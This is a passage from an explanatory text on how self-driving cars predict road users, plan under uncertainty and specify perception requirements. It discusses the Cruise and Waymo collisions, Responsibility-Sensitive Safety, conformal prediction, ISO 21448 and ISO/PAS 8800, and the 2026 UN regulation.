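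This rule sensibly excludes oddities that don't matter, but it also tends to exclude events the vehicle should have reacted to but didn't, which are the events a predictor most needs examples of. The dataset includes labels for what would have happened if the vehicle had acted differently, though Huang and colleagues describe these as risk assessments, not observed outcomes.

### A bus that bends

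On 23 March 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. According to CBS News (2023), the bus slowed down while pulling out of a stop. Autoblog (2023) reported that the car was travelling at about 10 mph (16 km/h) and braked too late.

The bus was articulated, with two rigid sections joined by a pivot. In its report to NHTSA, Cruise (2023) attributed the collision to an error in predicting the "unique movements of articulated vehicles". According to a passage of the report quoted by InsideEVs, the rear section came to hide the front section completely from the car's sensors. The software could then wrongly infer that the hidden front was still moving forward, and that the rear would follow, even while the bus was slowing.

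At 16 km/h, a car that reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 4 m, and the back of a bus is easy to detect. The problem was that the software based its forecast for the visible rear section on a guess about the hidden front section. Modelling the two sections as joined would have been sound if the software had also accounted for how quickly a guess about a hidden object goes out of date. A simpler forecast, based only on the rear section's measured motion, might well have prevented the crash. Cruise updated the software two days later and filed a recall for 300 vehicles.

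### A pickup facing backwards

On 11 December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. Waymo (2024) says the pickup was improperly towed and sat at a persistent angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. The company's chief safety officer said the software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks (Washington Examiner, *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*).

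In its explanation, the company did not say which path the software predicted. A car's heading is normally an excellent guide to where it will go next, because its wheels don't let it slide sideways and it seldom reverses for long. A predictor that treated the pickup as an independent vehicle would have predicted that it would move where it pointed or straighten out into a lane, but the tow truck was dragging it in a different direction. As with the bus, the perception system had apparently detected the object, and the error was in the assumption about how it was connected to something else. Predicting more trajectories doesn't protect against this error if they all start from the same assumption.

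A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Cars running the same software tend to make the same error in the same situation, whereas two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same unusual mistake within minutes of each other. Neither Waymo car carried passengers, and the damage was minor. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December, and the recall it filed in February 2024 covered up to 444 vehicles, according to KRTV.

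## Planning for the worst behaviour that can be assumed

In Phoenix, Waymo's software mispredicted the path of the towed pickup, and more forecasts built on the same assumption would not have helped. A planner can also work without estimating how likely each movement is. The developer sets limits on what a road user could do, such as a top speed and a maximum acceleration, and the planner looks for a path that stays safe for every movement within those limits. This works only if road users stay within the limits.

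### Reachable sets

The reachable set of a road user at a given time contains every position and speed that she could have by then. A planner computes and uses it in five steps:

1. It takes the measured position and speed and adds the measurement error, so the starting point is already a small region.
2. It applies the developer's limits on speed, acceleration and turning.
3. It moves the region forward in short time steps, each time adding everything the limits allow. It rounds the result up to a simple shape, such as a polygon, and never down.
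4. It removes whatever the developer has assumed away, for example oncoming cars that cross a solid line.
5. For each time step, it checks whether the region overlaps the space the car itself would occupy. A single overlap rules the path out.

The pedestrian at the kerb is 40 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. In this example, she stands 1.5 m from the strip of road the car will drive over, and the developer assumes that she can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² to a top speed of 3 m/s. Without measurement error, she could be up to 1 m from her starting point after one second and up to about 6.5 m away after 2.9 seconds, when the car would reach her. By then the set of positions she could reach covers the whole lane, so the planner can't commit now to driving past at a constant speed.

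It doesn't have to brake at once either, since it can watch her for as long as it is still able to stop. She needs 1.2 seconds to reach the car's path. If she sets off while the car is more than 23 m away, the car can stop in time. If she sets off when it is less than 17 m away, its front has passed before she gets there. Between 23 m and 17 m it can do neither. To close this window, the car must slow down until its stopping distance is no longer than the distance it covers in the time T that she needs. With response time t and deceleration a, this means

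v × t + v² ÷ (2a) ≤ v × T, or v ≤ 2a × (T − t).

The table uses the street scene's response time of 0.5 s and deceleration of 6 m/s². (The formula ignores the possibility that she walks into the side of the car.)

| Assumed acceleration of the pedestrian | Time she needs for 1.5 m | Highest safe speed of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1.7 s | 53 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 1.2 s | 31 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 1.0 s | 22 km/h |

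So the developer's choice of one number determines whether the car passes her at full speed or slows to 22 km/h. In the earlier example only 2% of pedestrians at the kerb stepped out, but the planner slows for all of them, because a reachable set doesn't distinguish likely movements from unlikely ones.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules of this kind in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car ahead. It assumes that the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, that the following car happens to be accelerating and goes on doing so until it responds, and that it then brakes only moderately. The gap has to be large enough for all of this to happen together:

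d = v₁ × t + ½ × a × t² + (v₁ + a × t)² ÷ (2b) − v₂² ÷ (2B).

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the following car and the lead car, t is the response time, a is the acceleration during that time, and b and B are the braking of the following car and the lead car. If d is negative, the rule sets it to zero.

Suppose one car is following another, both at 50 km/h, when the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The following car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 7.3 m before braking, reaching 15.4 m/s, and another 29.6 m while braking. The lead car stops after 12.1 m. The required gap is therefore 7.3 + 29.6 − 12.1, or about 25 m, which is 1.8 seconds of driving at 50 km/h.

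The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the following car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 15 m, though the driver behind it then has less time to react. If it brakes at 4 m/s² but never accelerates while following, 19 m is enough. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 3 m/s² while the lead car, on better tyres, can still brake at 8, it needs 35 m.

The rule also assumes that both speeds are known. If perception overestimates the lead car's speed by 1 m/s, the formula overestimates that car's braking distance and makes the required gap 1.8 m too short. A cautious planner can use the low end of the measured speed range. The camera pair described earlier measured speed to within about 0.64 m/s after a second of observation, so allowing for two standard errors adds about 2 m to the gap. This margin covers random error, but it covers camera bias only if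 the bias is small.

A lead car that runs into a stationary lorry stops almost on the spot, decelerating far harder than the 8 m/s² that the rule assumes. To allow for that, the gap would have to be 37 m. With a gap of 25 m, a following car that behaved as badly as the rule allows would hit the lead car at about 35 km/h, whereas one that held its speed and then braked at 6 m/s² would stop in 23 m. RSS deliberately accepts gaps that are too short for such cases. Its other rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places with limited visibility, and together they are meant to ensure that a car which follows them does not cause a collision, although it may still be involved in one.

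### "Reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, addresses which limits are fair to assume. For a set of common situations, such as following a car, driving beside one or approaching a pedestrian who may cross, it lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must contain. For following a car, for instance, the model needs a limit on how hard the lead car may brake. The assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which is more than what people usually do but less than everything physically possible.

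IEEE 2846 leaves the numbers to the developer. That makes sense for a standard that applies in many countries, since drivers and roads differ, but choosing the numbers is the hardest part. Two companies can follow the standard, one assuming that the car ahead brakes at up to 6 m/s² and the other at up to 8 m/s², and their cars will keep gaps of 21 m and 25 m. The standard's main benefit is that each company has to write its number down, so a regulator can ask where it came from.

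Measured behaviour can help a developer choose the limit but can't determine it alone. A developer might record thousands of emergency stops and set the limit so that only one stop in a thousand exceeds it. Whether one in a thousand is rare enough depends on how often the fleet encounters emergency stops and how bad the result is when one exceeds the limit. Extreme values are also supported by the fewest recordings.

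Assumptions about rules raise the same problem. If the planner assumes that oncoming cars keep to their side of the road, it can drive normally on a two-way street, but its reachable sets don't cover a wrong-way driver until the car is visibly on the wrong side. The planner can then drop the assumption for that driver and compute a larger set in whatever time is left. Formal proofs that a planner avoids collisions start from limits like these, so they hold only while other road users stay within them.

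### When every path looks unsafe

Wide limits can stop a car altogether. Suppose a car 5 m long has to merge into a lane moving at 50 km/h. If it keeps the 25 m gap to both the car ahead and the car behind, it needs an opening of 55 m. In busy traffic where drivers keep two seconds apart, the openings are 28 m. The car waits at the end of the slip road until the traffic thins out. Human drivers merge in front of it because the driver behind them eases off.

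Trautman and Krause described this as the "freezing robot" problem in 2010. When a robot moves through a crowd above a certain density, its planner calculates that every forward path might lead to a collision, so the robot stands still or makes pointless detours, although people walk through the same crowd easily. Trautman and Krause argued that this can happen even with an accurate forecast for each person on their own, because a dense crowd may have no wide enough opening until people make room for one another. Engineers had previously blamed poor forecasts and tried to shrink the uncertainty around each person.

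Their remedy was to model interaction with a planner that predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly, and gives more probability to combinations in which everyone gives way a little. On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, its paths were about as good as the pedestrians' own, or better. Recorded pedestrians cannot react to a robot, though, so this doesn't show that they would have made room for one.

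For a car, the remedy gives up some of the safety the limits were meant to provide. A planner that merges into a 28 m opening relies on the driver behind to slow down, and some drivers don't. Sun and colleagues' warning about an "others always yield" bias applies here, since a model trained on cooperative traffic will overestimate how much room people make. A reasonable compromise is to count on cooperation only while the car can still back out, for instance by edging towards the lane and checking whether the driver behind responds.

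Planning with a guaranteed fallback turns this idea into a procedure. In each cycle, perhaps ten times a second, the planner computes a preferred path, based on the likely forecast, and an emergency manoeuvre, usually a stop. The manoeuvre begins at the end of the next short piece of the path and stays clear of every reachable set. The car drives that piece only if such a manoeuvre exists. If the planner finds no new pair in the next cycle, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre it already has.

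This reduces freezing because the plan has to stay safe in the worst case only for the few seconds a stop takes, not for the whole trip through the junction. This principle lets the car in the street scene keep its speed for the first 17 m. The fallback still depends on the assumed limits on other road users' behaviour and can't account for anything perception missed. Stopping also isn't always safe, for example on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. Nor does the fallback solve the merge, which requires someone else to give way.

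### Limiting the worst cases instead of excluding them

Some planners keep the probabilities in a forecast but focus on the worse outcomes. In *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that methods with explicit safety margins usually assume a simple form for the uncertainty, such as normally distributed noise, which real traffic rarely follows. They also criticise planners that reduce a detailed forecast to one future. Their system generates many possible joint futures for up to ten nearby road users and plans a single path against all of them.

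The path has to satisfy a limit on conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes. Suppose a planner has 20 equally likely futures, and its path leaves a gap of 2 m in 18 of them, 0.5 m in one and no gap in the last. The average gap is 1.8 m, but the average over the worst tenth is 0.25 m. A planner that requires an average of at least 1 m over the worst tenth rejects the path.

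Meng and colleagues report better safety, progress and comfort than earlier planners on the Waymo and Argoverse 2 data. But a rare event influences the plan only if it appears in the samples. If a pedestrian steps out 2% of the time and the planner draws 20 independent futures, there is a 67% chance that she stays at the kerb in all of them. A reachable set would always include her step, which is also why planning with one makes the vehicle freeze more often than sampling does.

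### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to draw a region around a forecast with a stated chance of containing the actual outcome, even if the predictor is poor. For example, a developer might want regions with a 95% chance of containing a pedestrian's position three seconds from now.

An engineer takes 99 recorded cases that the predictor didn't train on and measures how far each forecast was from the true position. She sorts the 99 errors and picks the 95th smallest, say 2.4 m. For a new pedestrian, she draws a circle with a radius of 2.4 m around the forecast. In general, for n cases and a permitted failure rate α, she picks the error with rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here n = 99 and α = 0.05, so the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

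If nothing sets the new pedestrian's case apart from the 99 old ones, her error, still unknown, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are ordered from smallest to largest. It lies within the circle if its rank is 95 or lower, which has a 95% chance. This holds even if the errors are not normally distributed or the predictor is inaccurate, though a bad predictor produces a large circle.

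The condition that nothing sets the new case apart is called exchangeability. It means that the 100 cases would be just as probable in any other order. This condition is easily broken in driving. If the 99 cases come from Boston and the new pedestrian is in Singapore, she is not exchangeable with them. Ten frames of the same pedestrian also do not count as ten separate cases. The car's own behaviour can break the condition too, because a planner that uses the circles drives differently from the one in the recordings, and people respond to how it drives.

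Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all scenes. Suppose a child runs into the road in one scene in 100, and the circle misses the child's true position every time. If the circle contains the true position in 96% of the other scenes, overall coverage is 0.99 × 96%, or about 95%, so the guarantee is met even though the circle fails in every scene where it matters most.

A developer can calibrate separately for running children if she has at least 19 recorded cases, the minimum for a 95% region. She must also have thought of running children as a group, and the software must recognise during the drive that a pedestrian belongs to it. In an open context, no developer can meet these requirements for every group that matters.

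The 95% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With only 99 cases in a set, the true coverage of a particular circle typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. The figure applies to one forecast at a time. If the car has regions for five road users and the forecast errors are independent, all five will be inside their regions only 77% of the time.

Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, apply the method to motorway traffic. Its condition is comparatively plausible there because motorways have no pedestrians or junctions, so one stretch resembles the next far more than two city streets do. Their network observes three seconds of traffic and predicts the next five. It forecasts acceleration and turning rate, with an uncertainty for each. A simple model of vehicle motion then converts many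 random draws of these into positions. Disagreement between several networks gives the epistemic part of the uncertainty. These steps do not make the resulting regions the right size, so a conformal step calibrates them. Chugh and Dorn report that the regions can reach the target coverage, which is set separately for each moment of the forecast. They specify that this coverage is marginal, meaning that it holds on average.

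### Road users hidden from view

All of these methods start from a road user the car has detected. A child hidden behind a parked van has no measured position or track, so the planner has to assume that someone could be there. It can place an imaginary road user at the edge of each hidden area, assume a top speed, and compute a reachable set as before. It can also use earlier observations to rule out some possibilities. If the car saw that the space behind the van was empty a second ago, the planner only needs to consider people who could have got there since.

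The earlier formula shows how demanding this is. Suppose the car passes a row of parked vehicles with 1 m to spare, and a child becomes visible only as she leaves the gap between two of them. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she is in the car's path after 0.7 seconds, and the car may drive at no more than 9 km/h. If she runs at 3 m/s, she gets there in a third of a second, which is less than the car's response time, so no speed satisfies the rule. A car that had to guarantee it would never hit her could not use city streets with parked cars. Moving further out helps where there is room. Otherwise, the developer has to accept some chance of a collision and choose a speed that keeps collisions rare and mild.

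In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) try to learn how much caution each hidden area deserves. They criticise reachable sets as safe but too conservative, because these assume the worst might come out of every hidden area. They also consider direct forecasts of unseen vehicles too unreliable. Recordings contain few close calls with hidden vehicles, so the researchers generate their own. Their software places imaginary vehicles in lane segments the car cannot see, then produces paths designed to conflict with the car's while staying close to the road. From these scenes it builds a map that gives each half-metre square a risk score, based on how much traffic is likely there and where it could collide with the car.

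A small trained network estimates the scores from the road map and the car's field of view in under 7 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. The planner adds a penalty equal to the risk times the square of the car's speed, so the car slows down before it reaches a risky corner. The researchers compared planners on 100 scenes from Waymo's data. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit another road user, so a longer time is better.

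| Planner | Lowest time to collision (average) | Frames with under 3 s to a collision | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden areas | 3.6 s | 16.3 | 1.38 |
| Forecasts hidden vehicles' paths | 4.3 s | 14.4 | 1.24 |
| Reachable sets | 4.4 s | 10.6 | 0.30 |
| Learned risk map, recorded scenes only | 4.9 s | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| Learned risk map, with generated scenes | 7.7 s | 5.4 | 0.68 |

The generated scenes account for most of the gain in the lowest time to collision. On the other two measures, the map trained only on recorded scenes gives more than half of the improvement over the planner that ignores hidden areas. The reachable-set planner has by far the best risk score. Jia and colleagues attribute this to its low speeds, since the score penalises driving fast through risky squares. That may be right, but their results include no measure of progress, such as the time each planner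 took. A slow car also gets long times to collision. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the learned map is safer by some measures, but doesn't test whether it is less conservative.

In the test, each planner controlled only the car's speed along a fixed path, so the car could not steer around anything. The imaginary road users were all vehicles in lanes. The published method does not address cases such as a child emerging from between two parked cars, where there is much less warning.

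### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one on board struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the child suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV, directly into the car's path. It says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) at contact, and that she stood up at once and walked to the pavement. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

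The post doesn't name the model, but it is probably the one that Waymo (2022) described as a reference for its collision tests, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the one that slows to 6 mph instead of 14 mph must start braking about 0.3 seconds earlier. A machine could plausibly do that, and the lower speed would matter to a child who was hit.

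NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) also describes what happened before the child was visible. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign. The nine-year-old got out of the fifth, moved to its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban ahead. It was about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. The child reported minor injuries. The NTSB has given no impact speed and has not yet determined a probable cause.

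Those two miles per hour may have mattered. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. By Waymo's figures, the car's braking reduced it by at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the square of the speed is only 225, so with the same response the car would have stopped before reaching the point of impact. This calculation relies on the company's rounded numbers and assumes the child appears at the same distance. Waymo's comparison with a human driver doesn't test the effect of a lower starting speed, because the modelled human presumably also starts at 17 mph. It covers how well each driver reacts to a child in view, but not how fast a careful driver would pass a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

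NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is asking about the car's speed. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened its investigation five days after the collision, asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and describes the SUV as double-parked, where the NTSB describes a queue. NHTSA also asked how Waymo maps school zones and how its cars detect children and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times on 9 November 2026, mentions the investigation but gives no outcome.

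## Why the required behaviour cannot be fully specified

The Waymo car in Santa Monica detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, but still hit her. Whether it did what was required depends on how the requirement was worded. A test engineer can't use a requirement such as "detect pedestrians in time to stop" until somebody settles who counts as a pedestrian, how far away the car must detect them, how often it may fail, and in which situations.

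*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) distinguishes a concept specification, which defines what the system must perceive, from a performance specification, which states how well it must do so.

### Who counts as a pedestrian

Czarnecki and Salay use "pedestrian" as an example of a concept, defined as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. The definition is sensible, but problems with it soon appear.

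| Person | Pedestrian? | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Woman pushing a bicycle | Yes | Uber's software in Tempe labelled her a bicycle |
| Man on an electric scooter | No, he is a rider | Some other requirement has to cover him |
| Woman waiting at the kerb | Only if "road" includes the pavement | The car has to watch her before she steps out |
| Man lying in the lane | Yes | He has neither the usual outline nor the usual movement |
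| Someone in a mascot costume | Yes | The person labelling the picture may not think so |
| Wheelchair user | Depends on whether a wheelchair is a vehicle | She moves at about walking pace |

A developer could replace the definition with "any human being outside a car". This settles whom the car must not hit, but it groups together people who move differently. A scooter rider at 20 km/h covers 5.6 m in a second and a walker about 1.4 m, so the prediction step must still distinguish them.

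The concept specification therefore also lists what the system must know about each person, such as pose, size, motion and activity. Czarnecki and Salay would add the features that make people harder to perceive: lighting, how much of the person is hidden, clothing, the density of pedestrians and the surrounding situation. Even five levels per feature would give 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, and it isn't obvious which clothing level a mascot costume belongs to.

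### At what range, and with what error

The words "in time to stop" imply a range, which follows from the stopping distance. The table uses the street scene's response time of 0.5 s and its braking values of 6 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a slippery one.

| Speed | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 16 m |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 39 m |

The range that perception must achieve therefore depends on the car's speed and the road's grip, neither of which perception controls. If a parked van hides the pedestrian until she is 8 m away, no sensor on the car can meet any of these figures, and the planner has to slow the car beforehand. The requirement applies to the whole vehicle, and engineers must decide how to divide it among the components.

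The permitted error is harder to derive. Suppose a developer accepts one collision caused by a missed pedestrian in 100 million kilometres, and that the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 km. That makes 100,000 encounters, so the car may miss one pedestrian in 100,000. Suppose also that the detector gets ten frames in which to find her before the last chance to brake. If its misses are independent from frame to frame, the permitted miss rate p per frame satisfies

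p¹⁰ = 0.00001, so p ≈ 0.32.

If the goal is that a vehicle misses at most 0.001% of pedestrians in all ten of ten frames, the permitted miss rate per frame depends on how misses are related. If they are independent between frames, the detector may miss a pedestrian in 32% of frames. If it misses a given pedestrian either in all ten frames or in none, it may miss only 0.001% of pedestrians. The two limits differ by a factor of more than 30,000 for the same goal. As described in the section on measurement error, real detectors fall somewhere in between, and where they fall varies with the scene. A developer who writes "at most 5% missed per frame" into the performance specification is therefore making an assumption, knowingly or not, about how misses are related between frames.

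### The semantic gap

One could hope that these are early difficulties, and that enough patient work would finish the specification. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, argue that it would not. They define the semantic gap as the difference between what people intend a system to do, which is partly implicit and ambiguous, and the explicit specification that engineers build from. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

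1. A complete specification would have to state what the car should do in every situation it can meet.
2. A city is an open context, so developers can't foresee every such situation, and people will also change their behaviour as they adapt to automated vehicles.
3. The car is itself complex, with limited sensors and algorithms whose decisions engineers may be unable to predict.
4. No driver is there to take over, so the specification must also cover choices that people used to make by interpretation, ethical judgement and knowledge of the law, even where no completely safe option exists.

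From this they conclude that the written specification will always cover less than what people intend.

The step about the car's own complexity is the weakest. An engineer can state what a car should do without knowing what it will do, but does need to know the limits of its sensors to write an achievable requirement. The other steps are strong enough without this one. Burton and colleagues also concede that engineers of any complex system struggle to write down what its users want, so a city car differs from, say, a lift controller only in degree.

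A general rule can cover every situation without listing any. "Never hit a person", for example, applies to people in mascot costumes, on scooters or in vehicles not yet invented. But an engineer can't test a car against that rule without deciding which people, speeds and conditions to try, and a car that obeyed it absolutely could not drive past parked vehicles, because someone might step out from behind one. Developers can write a general requirement that leaves nothing out or a detailed one that they can check, but it is difficult to turn the first into the second without omitting something.

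### The deductive gap

Poddey and colleagues, the Bosch engineers who defined the open context, call a related problem the deductive gap. It concerns the reasoning that leads from the goal of acceptable safety to the detailed requirements:

1. Engineers derive each detailed requirement with the help of assumptions about the world.
2. A valid derivation guarantees its conclusion only if the assumptions are true.
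3. Assumptions about an open context rest on a finite selection of observations and expectations.
4. No finite selection can prove a general statement about such an environment, and a statement that is true today may be false next year.
5. So nobody can prove, by deduction alone, that a car which meets all the requirements is acceptably safe.

A requirement can follow logically from a developer's assumptions and still be inadequate because one of them is false. For example, if a developer assumes that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, it follows that the software needs to predict crossing only there. Software built to that requirement would not predict that a woman pushing a bicycle might cross a multi-lane road in the dark, away from a crosswalk.

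If everyone concerned could state exactly what they wanted, the semantic gap would close, but the deductive gap would remain because engineers couldn't predict from those statements what a vehicle would encounter on the street.

The argument rules out a proof of safety, but it leaves room for good evidence. Bridge designers also rely on unproven assumptions, and people still cross bridges. However, the loads on a bridge change slowly, and a designer can allow for uncertainty about them by doubling the strength of a beam. Doubling a car's braking power doesn't help if its software treats an object as road.

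### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. It allows for relevant situations that developers will not know about, and it sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the scenarios lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | An adult crosses in daylight and the car stops | A new type of delivery robot appears and the car happens to avoid it |
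| **Hazardous** | A pedestrian steps out from behind a van that the car passes too fast | A kangaroo stands in the lane, before Volvo's tests in Australia |

Developers have to shrink both the known and unknown groups of hazardous scenarios. For known scenarios, they can change the design or restrict where the car drives, but they have to find the unknown ones first. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't require the unknown hazardous group to be empty, which nobody could show. Scenarios can also become hazardous again when the street changes.

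The standard further divides functional insufficiencies into insufficiencies of specification, where the requirements are incomplete or wrong, and performance insufficiencies, where the technology can't meet the requirements. Suppose a car runs over a man lying in the lane. If the specification covers only upright people because nobody thought of people lying down, the car has an insufficiency of specification. If the specification covers "all people", the same car with the same software has a performance insufficiency. A developer can therefore reclassify specification problems as performance problems by writing requirements so broad that nothing falls outside them. This doesn't make the car safer, and it leads engineers to look for the fault in the detector when the real omission was the failure to consider people lying down.

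*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) works through an invented case in which a car approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The functional insufficiency is that the car can't correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. This stems from an insufficiency of specification, since nobody specified hidden areas that may contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. The remedy is to include hidden areas in the car's model of the world and require the car to respond to people who may be in them.

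The analysis is clear and useful, and it doesn't depend on what kind of software drives the car. But the safety goal in the example is that collisions with vulnerable road users must be prevented. The previous section calculated that, on a street with parked cars, no speed makes a collision impossible if a child runs out one metre from the car's path. The goal has to become "make such collisions rare and mild enough", and somebody must choose a number to define "enough". Nolte and colleagues do assume elsewhere in the example that people want a lower risk than human drivers cause, which is a starting point for that number.

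### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to components built with machine learning. (A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) The specification defines an AI model as one that produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". By this definition, nobody has written down the whole relation between such a component's input and output.

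The document instead sets out a development process that covers requirements on the data, the ways a trained model can perform inadequately, and monitoring of the model over the system's life. In the example with the parked cars, Nolte and colleagues derive a dataset requirement that an engineer can check, namely that the training data must contain labelled hidden areas.

According to Nolte and colleagues, the document assumes that the developer has already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle and written requirements for it. It then requires developers to trace the AI component's requirements back to the vehicle's, but gives no method for doing so. In the calculation above, one collision in 100 million kilometres became a miss rate of either 32% or 0.001% per frame, and a developer can follow a careful process for datasets without learning which of the two to aim for. Nolte and colleagues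 say that researchers are still looking for good safety measures for the whole vehicle, let alone ways to break them down into pass/fail criteria for its parts. They offer their own approach as a starting point.

### Letting the training data be the specification

If nobody can define a pedestrian in words, a few hundred thousand labelled pictures might define one instead. Pictures capture things that people recognise easily but struggle to describe, and a computer can automatically check a network's output against the labels.

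The difficulty begins with the instructions for the people who label the pictures. Czarnecki and Salay list seven sources of uncertainty in learned perception. One of these, disagreement about the concept, contributes to two others by making developers unsure which scenes to collect and leading labellers to mark the same scene differently. Czarnecki and Salay suggest measuring this disagreement by how often labellers' marks differ, but this covers a case such as a man stepping off a scooter only if the pictures include one. Ordinary mistakes also matter, because if labellers overlook one person in 1,000, the labels contain a hundred times as many misses as the stricter of the two requirements above allows the car.

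Labelled data also don't specify what a network should do in cases the examples don't cover. Two networks can classify every picture in the data set identically but classify a new picture, such as one of a mascot, differently. The data set also gives little information about which errors matter most. If 10 of 100,000 labelled pedestrians are lying in the road, missing all ten lowers a network's score by 0.01 percentage points, the same as missing ten people on a distant pavement.

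Training data cannot serve as the specification, because a specification has to make it possible to say that the data are wrong. Volvo's systems had learned from recordings of deer and elk. If those recordings had been the specification, failing to cope with a kangaroo would not have counted as an error. People do regard it as an error, so they must be judging the data by some other standard. Burton and colleagues make the more general point that learning spares engineers from specifying the behaviour, but they then have to demonstrate that what the network learned matches what people intended.

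### Narrowing the operational design domain

Restricting where and when the car drives shortens the specification. Burton and colleagues describe two kinds of restriction. Systems that can hand control back to a driver run on certain stretches of motorway in limited weather and may not be allowed to overtake. Driverless urban cars keep to areas with detailed maps and existing validation data. Burton and colleagues note that both kinds of restriction remove some of the function that people wanted.

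This is the soundest engineering of the three replies, but how much it helps depends on whether anyone controls who enters. In a fenced container yard with trained staff, the operator can require reflective vests, ban scooters and close the gate, and "detect pedestrians" comes close to a specification an engineer could complete. Pedestrians are prohibited on a motorway, but drivers get out of broken-down cars and road workers walk along the hard shoulder, so a specification that left out pedestrians would be reckless. On city streets, where robotaxis most need help, the restriction does almost nothing to narrow the range of people they may meet, for the reasons given in the first section.

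### Requiring human-level perception

A third way to avoid the list is to use human drivers as the standard, since they cope with mascots and scooters without such a list. The requirement to "perceive at least as well as a careful driver" applies in every situation, including those nobody has thought of.

Human and automated perception are hard to compare in isolation, because a human driver doesn't produce boxes with confidence scores. A researcher can observe only what the driver does with the car or where she looks. Burton and colleagues note that networks can already classify pictures more accurately than people. But such a network might also make a mistake that humans don't. In their example, it gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one frame and 26% in the next, with 67% for a road sign, although the two frames look identical to a person.

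An average hides differences in which pedestrians are overlooked. Suppose that attentive drivers overlook ten pedestrians in a million encounters, all of them in dark clothes at night, and that a car overlooks eight, all of them in daylight and in costume. The car meets the requirement, but the comparison doesn't show whether people would accept it. The comparison works better as a standard for the whole system's driving, where crashes and near misses can be counted and compared for human drivers and automated cars. The United Nations uses it this way.

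### What the UN regulation demands

The World Forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 in two votes, because two international agreements with different members apply. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, describes the two sets of rules as identical. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

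Neither vote put the rules into force immediately. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified its members of the 1958 version, draft Regulation No. 185. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement starts its own process to decide what to adopt. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead, and is taking comments until July 2027.

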